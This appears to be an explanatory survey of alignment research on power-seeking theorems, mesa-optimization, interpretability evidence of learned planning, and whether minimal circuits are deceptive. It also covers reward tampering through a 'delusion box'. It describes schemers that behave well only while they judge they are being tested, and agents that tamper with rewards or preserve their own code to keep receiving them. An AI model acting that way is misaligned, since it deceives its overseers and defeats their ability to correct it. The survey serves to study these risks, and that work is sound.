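| Agent's utilities | Rule out one outcome | Raise one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
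| Hard to please: 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

If most agents are easy to please, they will usually rule out the worst outcome, but if most are hard to please, they will usually raise the best one. Predicting the choice therefore requires knowing which kind of agent is more common, and the assumption of random goals doesn't settle that. Tarsney generalizes this example to prove that no complete ranking of options can be even weakly convergent.

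The problem largely disappears for positions of near-absolute power. An agent that can bring about any outcome with certainty can do at least as well by its own standards as in any other position, whether it is easy or hard to please. Being able to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty is almost as attractive. An agent with poor alternatives might therefore accept large sacrifices or risks to reach such a position. The theorems support much weaker conclusions about what an agent would do in a world where many agents hold each other in check and seeking power has significant drawbacks.

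This partly answers Thorstad, because it gives a reason an agent might want a great deal of power rather than just a little more. But power in Tarsney's sense needn't come at anyone's expense. If a group of friends are ordering a pizza and each would go along with whatever the others suggested, each of them has absolute power over the toppings. Power becomes at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't defer to each other. Tarsney also doesn't argue that real AI systems will have anything like random goals. The case for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is therefore "weakened" if it relies on the theorems alone, and rebuilding it requires evidence about the goals that training produces.

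## How to define a learned optimizer and test for one

Evidence about the goals that training produces is hard to interpret until someone specifies what having a goal would look like inside a trained network. "Optimizer" also needs a definition before anyone asks how common learned optimizers are. Training produces them all the time if a thermostat counts as one, but it may never produce any if the term covers only programs that list every option and score each one.

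### The 2019 definition

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that runs an internal search guided by an explicitly represented objective. A training method is an optimizer because it searches for parameter settings that perform well. If the network it finds is also an optimizer, they call that network a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" is a proposed opposite of "meta") and its objective the mesa-objective.

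Applying the definition to four systems shows what it requires:

- A thermostat may store a target temperature, which is a simple explicit objective. But it switches the heater on by a fixed rule and never compares options, so it isn't an optimizer.
- A lookup table that lists a winning move for every winnable chess position has no objective and does no search. Whoever filled in the table may have searched for the moves, but the table only retrieves them.
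- A traditional chess engine tries out sequences of moves, scores the resulting positions and picks the most promising move. It is clearly an optimizer, but not a learned one if programmers wrote the search.
- A network that has learned to copy a planner's moves could be either. It may have learned patterns that usually point to the planner's choice, or it may have learned to plan.

Watching the network's moves in familiar positions won't show whether it is an optimizer in the last case, because the definition concerns internal structure, not behaviour. The difference between an optimizer and a set of memorized patterns matters most in unfamiliar situations. Memorized patterns might stop working there, while Hubinger and colleagues expect an optimizer to keep pursuing its objective, since it computes each action from that objective.

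They also admit that there is "no general and precise definition" of an optimizer, which makes it hard to tell whether a given network is one. They assume that search is sufficient to give a system a coherent objective, but say it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient.

### Definitions by behaviour and by effect

Under a behavioural definition, a system pursues X if we can predict its behaviour by assuming that it does. Hubinger and colleagues call an objective inferred this way the behavioural objective. Even a bottle cap has one, because we can predict what it does by assuming that its goal is to behave like a bottle cap. The twitching robot counted as a perfect maximizer for the same reason. Measures like MEG reduce this problem by fixing in advance which variables the goal may concern.

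Researchers can apply a behavioural definition without understanding the network's internals, and it covers every system whose aims show in its actions. But it misses any goal that a system isn't currently acting on. This is a serious gap when the worry is scheming, because a schemer behaves in training as if it shared its developers' goals.

Another approach defines an optimizer by its effects on the world. *Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022) quotes Alex Flint's definition of an optimizing system as a physical process that moves part of the world towards a small set of target states, from a wide range of starting points and despite disturbances. To test a thermostat, we could open a window for ten minutes and see whether the room returns to 20 degrees.

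We can also measure a process's optimization power by how small a target it reaches. A process that reliably reaches one of 4 states out of 4,096 equally likely ones narrows the possibilities by a factor of 1,024, or 10 bits. But in *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski points out that a thermostat or a guided missile takes only one path, so measuring its power this way requires a judgement about what else could have happened.

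The definition by effect includes plants, which achieve complicated things without any apparent representation of a target, and a marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl. It misses systems that plan but fail, such as a chess engine that searches thousands of positions and always loses to a stronger one.

| System | Optimizer by mechanism? | By behaviour? | By effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | Yes | Yes |
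| Lookup table of winning moves | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chess engine | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it usually wins |
| Network that copies a planner | Depends on what it learned | Yes | Yes, if it usually wins |

The best definition of a learned optimizer depends on which danger one is worried about. Demski distinguishes selection, which gets feedback on many options before choosing one, from control, which has to act well along the one path it takes. The 2019 definition covers only selection. Demski argues that a powerful control process could also be severely misaligned, though not by explicitly planning to betray anyone. Someone worried about scheming therefore has good reason to look for internal search, but finding none wouldn't show that a system is safe.

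### Why "search" is hard to define

Suppose a navigation program compares 1,000 routes and picks the fastest. Its programmers add a rule, learned from past trips, that discards most bad routes in advance, so the program compares only 100. A better rule leaves 10, and a perfect one leaves only the fastest route. The final program compares nothing, so it seems to be using a heuristic rather than searching, but none of the improvements seems to be the point at which the search stopped.

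*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* uses "search" only for processes that evaluate a number of candidates and return the best. John Wentworth replies that search is any method that takes a problem from a broad class and returns a plan that solves it. By this definition, a person who solves a problem by analogy is searching, even if they consider very few possible answers.

The author objects that this definition would include Gauss–Jordan elimination, a standard procedure that solves systems of linear equations without trying out any solutions. Another reader objects that it would include lookup tables. Wentworth answers that the definition excludes methods specific to a small number of problems, but how many problems a method has to solve to count is also a matter of degree.

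The candidates that a system compares may not look like solutions. NicholasKees and janus note that a chess player might search over threats instead of moves, since any good plan has to deal with those threats. Strong players also treat familiar groups of pieces as single units. An experimenter who looked only for lists of possible moves could miss both kinds of search.

*Searching for Searching for Search* tries to define search in a way that covers every case. It describes a process that starts with sets of possible actions, intermediate points or outcomes, and repeatedly generates new sets until it settles on one action. The author concludes that this definition is too broad to help anyone find search in a network, and suggests looking for individual steps, such as generating, evaluating or eliminating options. The author also warns that a search may have no consistent objective, in which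 case finding it wouldn't reveal the model's overall objective.

*Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation* clarifies the question by distinguishing two kinds of optimizer. A direct optimizer works out a solution to each new problem as it arises. An amortized optimizer learns a general mapping from problems to solutions, then applies it to new problems with little computation. A delivery robot is a direct optimizer if it compares routes on a map, and an amortized one if it has learned from thousands of earlier deliveries which way to turn. Many systems combine the two, such as the Go program AlphaGo, which used learned guesses to guide its search.

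On this view, the worry about learned optimizers is that training an amortized optimizer will create a direct optimizer inside it. The direct optimizer could run within a single pass through the network, or across several passes if later passes can read what earlier ones wrote. Language models that reason in writing already do something like the second. A model that writes out three plans, lists their drawbacks and chooses one is searching in a fairly ordinary sense, though its objective may come from the user's request.

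Hidden planning is harder to establish. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* compares a network to a chess grandmaster who has one second to move. The grandmaster can't search far in that time and relies on heuristics developed over years of slower search. According to the post, most networks will probably use a messy mixture of heuristics and partial search, and get gradually better at it. If so, testing for specific abilities is more useful than asking whether a network "really" searches.

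### Looking ahead in chess

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested a network for look-ahead, which means representing later moves and using them to choose the next one. The network comes from Leela Chess Zero, a program that normally combines it with a hand-written tree search. The researchers switched off the search, so the network picked each move in a single pass. Leela's developers had trained this network on the results of an earlier model's tree search, so it is a real example of a network that imitates a planner.

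The researchers selected 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version didn't. For each puzzle, they changed the board slightly so that the best move was different. They then ran the network on the original board, but replaced its activations for one square with those from the changed board. If this makes the network much less likely to find the right move, the network must have been using the information stored at that square.

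One important square was the destination of the player's second move, after the opponent's reply. Replacing its activations in the tenth layer reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the changed square and the first move's destination, the largest effect among the other squares averaged 0.55. A probe, a small model trained to read information from activations, identified the second move's destination 92% of the time, compared with 15% using a copy of the network with random parameters.

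This is strong evidence of look-ahead, but it shows neither search nor an internal objective. Jenner and colleagues followed a single line of play and didn't test whether the network compares several. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one possible sequence. That is closer to search, but a network could consider two sequences without scoring them and choosing the better one.

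Look-ahead may also fail to control what the network does. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the tests on puzzles whose solutions the network appears to "forget", and attributes these failures to learned priors that override the look-ahead. So a researcher who finds a planning process inside a network still has to check how much of the network's behaviour it explains.

### Planning in Sokoban

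Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that had learned the game from reward alone, with no planner to copy and no built-in model of the game. Its network is recurrent, meaning it applies the same layers repeatedly, here three times before each move.

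The researchers counted an agent as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions. To test whether the agent formed plans, they trained probes to predict from each square's activations whether the agent would later step there or push a box from there, and in which direction. Together, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. When they made the agent wait five steps before moving, the predicted routes became more accurate, as we would expect if the agent was using the time to plan.

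The evidence for evaluation is less conclusive. In some levels, the agent first seemed to plan an obvious route, then switched to another when that route was blocked. These examples are suggestive, but Bush and colleagues present them as qualitative evidence.

To test influence, they built levels with a short route and a long one, then altered the activations so that the agent would represent the long route as its plan. They altered each of the network's three layers separately.

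| Route they altered | Success with the probes' directions | Success with random directions |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own path | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| A box's path | 56–81% | 4–32% |

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined how a network of the same type builds its plans. They found sets of activations, which they call path channels, that each represent movement in a particular direction. The network starts paths at boxes and targets, then extends them one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative values that travel back along a path and erase its last few steps, which lets another path replace it. When paths conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker one.

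Erasing what the 59 path channels had stored from the previous step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, and doing it to a random 37 of the path channels reduced it by 41.3%. The researchers also used their account to improve the network, which had trained only on 10 × 10 boards. Making the connections that extend paths 1.4 times as strong let it solve a 40 × 40 level.

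This is the best evidence here of learned search, because it shows how the network generates possible paths, rejects some and settles on others. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* predicted that networks trained on mazes or chess wouldn't repeat one clean procedure, but it allowed one exception, saying the argument would need rethinking for recurrent networks like this one. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a Sokoban network without recurrence, which suggests that recurrence makes planning easier to learn but isn't essential.

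### Planning in language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) explains why a model may not be planning ahead even if a probe can predict its later tokens from its current activations. A probe could easily predict the future output of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, but the model doesn't need a plan to write that sequence.

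They require two kinds of causal evidence. In forward planning, a representation of a later word causes the model to write that word. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write something earlier that prepares for it. Suppose a model that reads "The capital of Texas" already represents "Austin". If that representation only makes the model write "Austin" after "is", the model meets the first condition but not the second, since it would have written "is" without the representation.

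Hanna and Ameisen describe a 2025 experiment by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic that meets both conditions. Given a line of verse ending in "grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The researchers found that the model represented "rabbit" before writing the line, and that changing this representation changed both the final word and the words leading up to it. This shows that the model planned towards a particular word, but not that it scored several possible lines and chose the best. The planned word was also a target for only one line, which is much narrower than an objective that guides the model's behaviour in general.

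Hanna and Ameisen then tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. One task was to continue sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the next word should be "an" because "accountant" follows. The 14-billion-parameter model produced "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it, while the two smallest models always produced "a". Switching off the representations of the planned word made correct uses of "an" less likely. When models had wrongly produced "a", strengthening these representations fivefold greatly raised the probability of "an".

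The same models did much less planning in verse. The larger ones completed more than half of 985 couplets with a rhyme and often identified a rhyme in advance, but even they didn't shape the rest of the line to lead up to it. *What's the plan?* (2026), which uses a similar two-part definition, does report evidence of planning, in 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The two papers measure planning differently, and they may disagree partly because one requires a stronger effect on the intervening words than the other.

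Studies that use weaker definitions find planning more easily. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) uses as evidence of planning the share of variation in future tokens that the activations predict. This share approached 100% for one model as its earlier outputs accumulated. By Hanna and Ameisen's standard, this could simply mean that the output had become predictable. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) explicitly distinguishes representations that are merely compatible with planning from those that interventions show the model is using.

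NicholasKees and janus doubted that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, could do much internal search, because a single pass has a fixed number of steps. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) describes a transformer with k layers that performs depth-first search, which follows one path until it fails and then backtracks. It can look 1 + 2ᵏ⁻³ steps ahead, which is 9 steps with 6 layers and 129 with 10. The paper proves that training can find this solution, but the proof assumes carefully chosen examples of written reasoning, so it doesn't show that ordinary training on text will teach a transformer to search.

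### Looking for the objective

None of these experiments clearly identifies an objective of the kind the 2019 definition requires. Bush and colleagues made their agent take a longer route, but it still put every box on a target, so they had changed its plan but not its goal. The network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied does represent where the targets are, but its tendency to put boxes on them seems to come from how it starts, extends and cancels paths. It is debatable whether that counts as explicitly representing an objective. In a 2026 presentation, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, the same team calls the network "a mesa-optimizer model organism", meaning a simple case for studying the phenomenon. That description seems fair insofar as the network searches, but it is less certain that the network has the required kind of objective.

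NicholasKees and janus suggest a way to get better evidence. A general-purpose search has to accept different goals, so the part that represents the goal may be separate from the rest. Researchers could look for such a part in the Sokoban network and try to change it so that the agent pushes boxes into corners instead. If changing only that part led the same planning process to solve the new task, the network would have both search and an explicit objective. Moving the target squares on the board wouldn't be enough, because the agent would still be pursuing its original goal.

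The claim that training can produce internal search is therefore "strengthened", at least for small networks that solve puzzles. The claim that such networks also have explicit objectives is "relocated", because it depends on whether the networks store their goals separately from the methods for pursuing them.

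## What compression and minimal circuits show about how common learned optimizers are

The Sokoban experiments show that training can produce a network that searches. One such network is enough to show this, but a forecast about future AI systems also depends on how many of them will search. People often use the same arguments to claim that training can produce such networks and that it commonly will. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Hubinger said that we should "actually expect" training to produce models that search, because search generalizes. Hubinger and colleagues were more cautious in their 2019 paper, where they wrote that the conditions under which training finds optimizers were "very poorly understood" and described tasks on which they wouldn't expect any. For example, a few simple rules are enough to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a network that learns the game doesn't need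 to search.

An argument can show that learned optimizers are possible without showing that they are common. Readers can tell the two apart by checking whether the conclusion covers some task or most tasks, and whether it applies to an ideal training method or the ones people use.

### How a search routine can replace a table

According to the compression argument in the 2019 paper, some tasks require a very complicated policy, but training methods generally favour simple learned algorithms. A search procedure is a compressed form of the policy it carries out, because it works out each response when needed instead of storing them all. Training therefore has some tendency to find search procedures.

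Suppose a robot must escape mazes, and each route to an exit passes 200 junctions where it can turn left or right. Storing one route takes 200 bits. A routine that reads a map, tries routes and returns one that reaches the exit takes 5,000 bits, however many mazes there are.

| Number of mazes | Table of routes, in bits | Search routine, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 5,000 |
| 25 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
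| 26 | 5,200 | 5,000 |
| 1,000 | 200,000 | 5,000 |

The search routine and the table are equally long at 25 mazes. If a program's weight halves with each extra bit, as it did for the parcel rules, the search routine is 2²⁰⁰ times as likely as the table at 26 mazes. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a single maze could be enough to favor the search routine. If the maze's route had 6,000 junctions, the search routine would be shorter than the list of turns, so a training method that strongly preferred short programs might, after seeing only that maze, find a routine for solving every maze.

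The robot could also follow a simple rule: keep its left hand on the wall. This gets it from the entrance to the exit of any maze whose walls are all connected. If the rule takes 300 bits, it is always shorter than the search routine, and shorter than the table once the table covers two or more mazes. It compares no routes and represents no objective, so a preference for short programs would favour a policy that isn't an optimizer. If the robot had to take the shortest route, following the wall would no longer be good enough, and the same preference might favour search.

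The claim that optimizers are common therefore depends on the further premise that search is usually the shortest program that performs well enough. Hubinger and colleagues present a learned optimizer as one example of a compressed policy, but they don't assert this premise.

They also give a simple model of why varied environments should favour search. Suppose there are N kinds of environment, each requiring a completely different policy, and training can supply P bits of optimization power in total. It costs f(x) of those bits to produce a network that can itself supply x bits in whatever environment it meets. Training divides what is left among the N kinds, so the total for each is

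(P − f(x))/N + x.

Suppose P is 10,000 and f(x) = 10x². The table shows the value of x that gives the highest total.

| Kinds of environment (N) | Best x | Training's contribution to each | Total | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 499.5 | 500.5 | 500 |
| 200 | 10 | 45 | 55 | 50 |
| 600 | 30 | 1.7 | 31.7 | 16.7 |

Search hardly matters with 20 kinds of environment, but with 600, training works best when 90% of the effort goes into producing a network that searches.

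Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that many of the model's assumptions are questionable. N depends on how we divide up the environments. If following the wall works in all 600 mazes, they are all one kind for this purpose, and training can supply the whole policy. The model also assumes that training finds the best division of effort. But gradient descent changes a network in small steps, each of which usually has to improve its performance, and a partly built search routine may not improve it at all. So a short program can have very poor reachability, which is Hubinger and colleagues' term for how easily training can get to an algorithm.

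### The cost of running a search

Program length doesn't include running time. Suppose the robot can read a route from its table in 200 steps, but has to take 20,000 steps to search a map. If each step counts as much as c bits of program length, the costs for m mazes are 200m + 200c for the table and 5,000 + 20,000c for the search routine. They are equal when

m = 25 + 99c.

With c = 0, the search routine wins when there are more than 25 mazes, as before. With c = 1, the threshold rises to 124 mazes, and with c = 10, to 1,015. If the robot must answer within 10,000 steps, it can't use this search routine. This is why Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on program length to favour learned optimizers and a penalty on running time to disfavour them.

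They also expect memory to make optimizers more likely, since a network that can store intermediate results and return to them has more time to finish a search. The Sokoban agent fits this prediction, because Bush and colleagues found that its plans emerged during training together with its ability to benefit from extra computation before moving. Language models that write out their reasoning also have far more time to search than a single pass through the network allows.

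### Christiano's question about the smallest circuit

In 2018 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a task could contain an agent with aims of its own. A Boolean circuit is a network of logic gates, such as AND and NOT, and its size is the number of gates. Because the network has no loops, repeating a step 1,000 times takes 1,000 copies of the gates for that step. A small circuit must therefore have a short description and also do little computation.

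Christiano suspected that the smallest circuit that solves a task would not be a schemer. Suppose a schemer is a circuit of 10,000 gates, and 300 of them compute whether it is still being tested and should therefore behave well. If the answer is "yes" in every situation that the task includes, we can replace those 300 gates with a fixed "yes". The new circuit has 9,700 gates and solves the task equally well, so the schemer wasn't the smallest circuit. The argument only requires that a smaller circuit exists, even if the scheming is so entangled with the rest of the computation that nobody could find the gates to remove.

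*Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (Hubinger, 2019) explains that if this reasoning worked for every task, developers might be able to prevent scheming just by penalizing computation heavily enough during training. They wouldn't need to read a model's goals or test it in every situation where it might misbehave. The 2019 paper on learned optimizers includes a stronger conjecture, which it describes as speculative, that the smallest circuit for a problem can't be an optimizer at all, even one with the intended objective.

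Some tasks may require a circuit to contain something like an agent. Predicting a chess player's moves, for instance, might require a process that plans much as the player does. A result that covered only such tasks wouldn't be very surprising, so the interesting cases are tasks that don't require an agent.

### Hubinger's argument step by step

Hubinger tried to show that minimal circuits can be deceptive even so. The argument goes from a set of tasks to a single task:

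1. Represent each task T as an MDP with a probability distribution over starting states. Let V_T(π) be the expected total reward of policy π on that task. Let C(π, x) be a test that is true if π behaves deceptively in state x. Call π deceptive on a task if the test is true in at least one of the task's states.
2. Take a set of tasks and a required score B. Let π_learn be the smallest circuit whose average value of V_T over the set is at least B. Assume that it works by searching for a policy that suits the current task and then running it.
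3. Assume that the set includes a task, T_bad, on which the policy that π_learn finds and runs is deceptive.
4. Combine all the tasks into one large task, T*. Its states are the states of the original tasks, kept separate. At the start, chance picks one of the tasks with equal probability, and the agent then stays within it. Actions and rewards are unchanged.
5. The expected reward on T* is the average of the expected rewards on the original tasks. A circuit therefore scores at least B on T* exactly when it averages at least B over the set, so the smallest circuit for T* is π_learn.
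6. The states of T_bad are among the states of T*, so the smallest circuit for T* is deceptive.

To illustrate step 5, suppose a circuit scores 9, 8 and 4 on three tasks, an average of 7. In the combined task, it faces each with probability 1/3, so its expected score is also 7. If B is 7, the circuit passes in both cases.

The original tasks might each be to classify an image given a set of labelled examples. People solve such tasks by training a model on the examples, and Hubinger thinks the smallest circuit might do the same. Suppose model A takes 1,000 gates to find and 200 to run, while model B takes 5,000 to find and 100 to run. The smallest circuit would use A because its total is lower, even though B takes fewer gates to run. So penalizing the whole circuit's size doesn't guarantee a small model inside it, and the argument that small circuits have no room for scheming may not apply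 to that model.

The circuit searches for a policy that performs the task well, and the easiest one to find happens to be deceptive, so in a sense the circuit itself isn't scheming. Hubinger suggests that the counterexample might fail if training could make the circuit search only among minimal circuits, but leaves open how to do this.

### What the proof assumes

A commenter on *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* noticed that the proof doesn't use any property of deception. The test C could check for anything, such as whether a circuit labels a parcel as a penguin. The same algebra would then show that if the smallest circuit for a set of tasks does this on one of them, there is a single task whose smallest circuit does it too.

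The commenter also pointed out that the proof doesn't need π_learn to search. It could be a table of responses or a tangle of rules, provided that it is the smallest circuit for the set and is deceptive on at least one member. The converse is trivial, because a single task is also a set with one member. What the proof establishes is therefore that two statements are equivalent:

- For some set of tasks, the smallest circuit that reaches a given average score is deceptive on at least one of them.
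- For some single task, the smallest circuit that reaches a given score is deceptive.

Neither statement follows from the proof on its own. To get the second, we need some reason to believe the first.

Hubinger agreed that the proof could be more general, but replied that the details about search give "a plausible story" for why the assumptions should hold. The argument therefore depends on step 3, the assumption that a fast search over models can select a deceptive one. Hubinger supports this by arguing that the simplest program for a complex task is probably an optimizer with a simple objective, that many such optimizers would do well in training because they benefit from being selected, and that the vast majority of objectives aren't aligned. This is very close to the counting argument for scheming, so it also fails to establish how much weight a search over models would give to each objective.

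Another commenter doubts that the smallest circuit would search at all, arguing that removing unnecessary computation removes deception but should also remove search, because the circuit could contain the result of the search instead. Hubinger replies that storing results becomes impractical with enough tasks, since a table of results grows with each new task while a learning algorithm doesn't. Hubinger's example is finding the lowest point of any bowl-shaped curve. For a curve of the form ax² + bx + c, where a is positive, the formula −b/2a gives the lowest point without a search. For arbitrary bowl-shaped curves, Hubinger would be surprised if anything were much faster than a step-by-step method like gradient descent. The commenter accepts that a complete table wouldn't work but still expects the fastest solution to be a combination of very good heuristics, and both could be right about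 different tasks.

If we grant step 3, the result shows that penalizing computation fails to rule out deception on at least one task. It doesn't show how many tasks are like this, or whether any ordinary task is one of them. Hubinger notes that the example "does not straightforwardly generalize to actual machine learning systems", and accepts that a penalty on running time might still be part of a solution.

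### Whether gradient descent looks for short programs

Even a theorem about most minimal circuits would be little evidence about trained networks unless training tended to find minimal circuits. *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* argues that training doesn't tend to find them. A program's description length is a strange thing for training to minimize, because it ignores running time. One of the shortest programs for sorting a pack of cards shuffles it until the cards happen to be in order. With ten cards, this takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average.

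Designers usually fix a neural network's size and the amount of computation in each pass before training starts. Gradient descent then adjusts the parameters to perform well within those limits. Suppose the robot's network has room for a million bits. A table of routes for 5,000 mazes fits, and replacing it with a 5,000-bit search routine would leave most of the space empty without making the network smaller or faster. Searching would also use computation that the network could have used for better heuristics. According to the post, it is mostly human programmers who prefer search with a simple objective, because they write short programs to save time.

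The post allows for exceptions. Randomly generated mazes may have no shortcuts to learn, so search is at little disadvantage there, and even a slight preference for simplicity could be decisive. Evolution also differs from gradient descent because it has to specify a brain through a limited amount of DNA. Hubinger and colleagues made the same point in 2019, noting that deep learning adjusts parameters directly and has no such bottleneck. That evolution produced humans, who search, is therefore weaker evidence about gradient descent than it first seems.

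Some commenters defend the compression argument. One argues that gradient descent can favour short programs without measuring their length, because more parameter settings implement them, just as more of the 10-bit programs implemented the intended parcel rule. The post's author answers that this isn't true of every model. For example, if a model is a square grid of numbers that multiplies its input, almost every setting of those numbers computes something that can't be described more briefly than by listing them all.

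Madhow and Wang's theorem, from the discussion of counting, supports the commenter's view for deeper networks, because it shows that randomly chosen parameters favour patterns a smaller network could represent. But a small network is quick to run as well as short to describe, so this bias wouldn't necessarily favour a routine whose description is short only because it repeats the same steps 20,000 times.

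John Wentworth's *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022) gives another reason to expect inner search. Trying every option is the slowest kind of search. Many heuristics work across a wide range of problems, so a general search that uses them can be much faster. Suppose they add 1,000 bits to the maze routine but cut its running time from 20,000 steps to 400. The crossing point is then m = 30 + c, so with c = 10, search has the advantage above 40 mazes instead of 1,015. This is a good reply to the objection about running time, as long as such heuristics exist for the task and training can find them. But it doesn't show that the resulting process compares many options, which is what the original post means by search.

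Hubinger also suggests that if most patterns in the real world are simple, any procedure that learns them well must prefer simple models to some extent. This argument supports a preference for simple models in general, which includes simple rules such as following a wall as well as simple optimizers.

Part of the disagreement disappears once we separate the two claims. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* explains in its comments that Hubinger was asking whether a penalty on computation can rule out deception, while the post is about what training does by default. One counterexample is enough to answer Hubinger's question, but even many might not show what training does by default.

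### When trained networks stop memorizing

Experiments on small transformers test a choice much like the one between a table and a routine. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained them on mixtures of tasks and varied the number of tasks. In one setting, each task is an urn containing balls of several types in fixed proportions. The network receives a sequence of balls drawn from one urn and predicts the next. It can memorize the training urns and infer which one the balls came from, or it can use a general method that works for any urn.

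They modelled training as a competition between these two solutions. After t training steps, the logarithm of the odds in favour of memorizing is

γt^(1−α) ΔL − ΔK.

Here ΔL is how much better memorizing fits the training data, ΔK is how much larger its complexity penalty is, and γ and α are constants. Suppose α is 0.5, γΔL is 1 and ΔK is 100. The general method has the advantage until step 10,000, when √t reaches 100. If more urns raise ΔK to 200, it keeps the advantage until step 40,000.

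The real networks behaved much as this predicts. They often learned the general method first and then switched to memorizing, and the switch came later when there were more tasks. With only three fitted constants, the model's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the networks' predictions in the urn setting. Wider networks memorized more, which suggests that for a fixed set of tasks, the pressure to compress weakens as networks grow.

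This is good evidence for one part of the compression argument, that many varied tasks favour a compact general method over a table. The general method for urns counts the balls of each type, adds one to each count, and divides by the sum of the new counts. If there are 8 types and 3 of the first 8 balls are red, it gives red a probability of 4/16 for the next draw. But this method isn't search, because no step compares candidate answers against an objective. So compression can make general methods common without making optimizers common.

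The switch from memorizing to generalizing may also depend on learning speed rather than simplicity. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, trained a small transformer to label an item that also appears, with its label, earlier in the input. The network can memorize the labels of all the training items or learn to copy the label from the input. It memorized when there were far fewer than about 10,000 items and copied when there were far more. Nguyen and Reddy found that separate parts of the network learn the two solutions, and that the result depends on which part learns faster, not on limited capacity for memorizing. They add that capacity could be the limiting factor in other architectures.

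Near 10,000 items, some runs memorized and others copied, depending on the random seed, and few ended up in between. A researcher who found copying in one network would therefore know that training can produce it, but would need many runs to estimate how common it is.

The kind of simplicity that training favours also varies. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) models this preference as two-part compression, which minimizes the length of the model plus the length of the data encoded with it, and shows that the preferred features depend on the amount of data. For instance, suppose a set of maze heuristics takes 1,000 bits to describe, and correcting its mistakes takes another 0.5 bits per maze. The heuristics give a shorter total than a perfect 5,000-bit search routine when there are fewer than 8,000 mazes. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) reports that networks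 learned simpler mappings faster in most settings, but that one combination of network and optimizer reversed the preference that a different optimizer produced.

Whether we should expect training to produce learned optimizers therefore depends on how often search is the best general method for the tasks developers use, and on whether their training methods favour programs that are short, quick or easy to learn. Researchers could investigate this by training several hundred networks on maze-like games, varying the number of levels, the computation available before each move and the random seed, and then measuring what proportion of the networks form plans, using the tests Bush and colleagues used. We can't estimate that proportion from the chess and Sokoban networks, because researchers chose games where planning obviously helps.

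## How an agent's design decides whether it tampers with its reward

The claim that a capable enough agent will seize its reward channel is usually about agents that designers specify directly, not agents that training produces. We can test such a claim by varying the agent's design while keeping its abilities and environment the same. If the conclusion no longer follows when one part of the design changes, it depended on that part, not just on capability.

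### The delusion box

Dixon-Luinenburg (2020), writing on the forum LessWrong, bases the claim on the fact that a reinforcement-learning agent's utility depends only on its inputs. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had earlier argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel. AIXI is Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal reinforcement learner, which no real computer could run.

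*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) models reward tampering. At each step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and a program for a "delusion box", which can change every observation before it reaches the agent. The reward, a number between 0 and 1, is part of the observation, so the box can change it too.

Let p be the probability that the agent gives to the box existing, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects without using the box. Programming the box to show a reward of 1 forever is worth at least p per step. Leaving the box alone is worth at most pr̄ + (1 − p), because no agent can earn more than 1 even if the box doesn't exist. The agent will therefore use the box once

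p > 1/(2 − r̄).

If the agent expects an average reward of 0.5 without the box, it needs to be 67% sure that the box exists. If it expects 0.9, it needs to be 91% sure. An agent that explores well can become that confident, so the informal claim holds for this design.

Ring and Orseau then changed what the agent maximizes, but kept its idealized ability to reason:

- An agent whose goal is to observe something in particular uses the box to show itself that observation.
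- An agent that scores points for predicting its next observation uses the box to produce a predictable sequence.
- An agent that seeks knowledge doesn't keep using the box, because the box hides the complicated world it could be learning about.

So even in this early model, tampering depended on the agent's design. Ring and Orseau present these results as arguments rather than full proofs. They also consider a world that can rewrite the agent's code. In a simple case, the optimal reward-maximizing agent behaves exactly like one that aims only to preserve its code, because it must survive to keep receiving its fake rewards.

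### Utility based on a model of the world

The knowledge-seeking agent avoids the box, but few people want an agent that only seeks knowledge. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proposes a design for ordinary tasks. The agent learns a model of its environment, then calculates utility from what the model implies about the environment's state, not directly from its observations.

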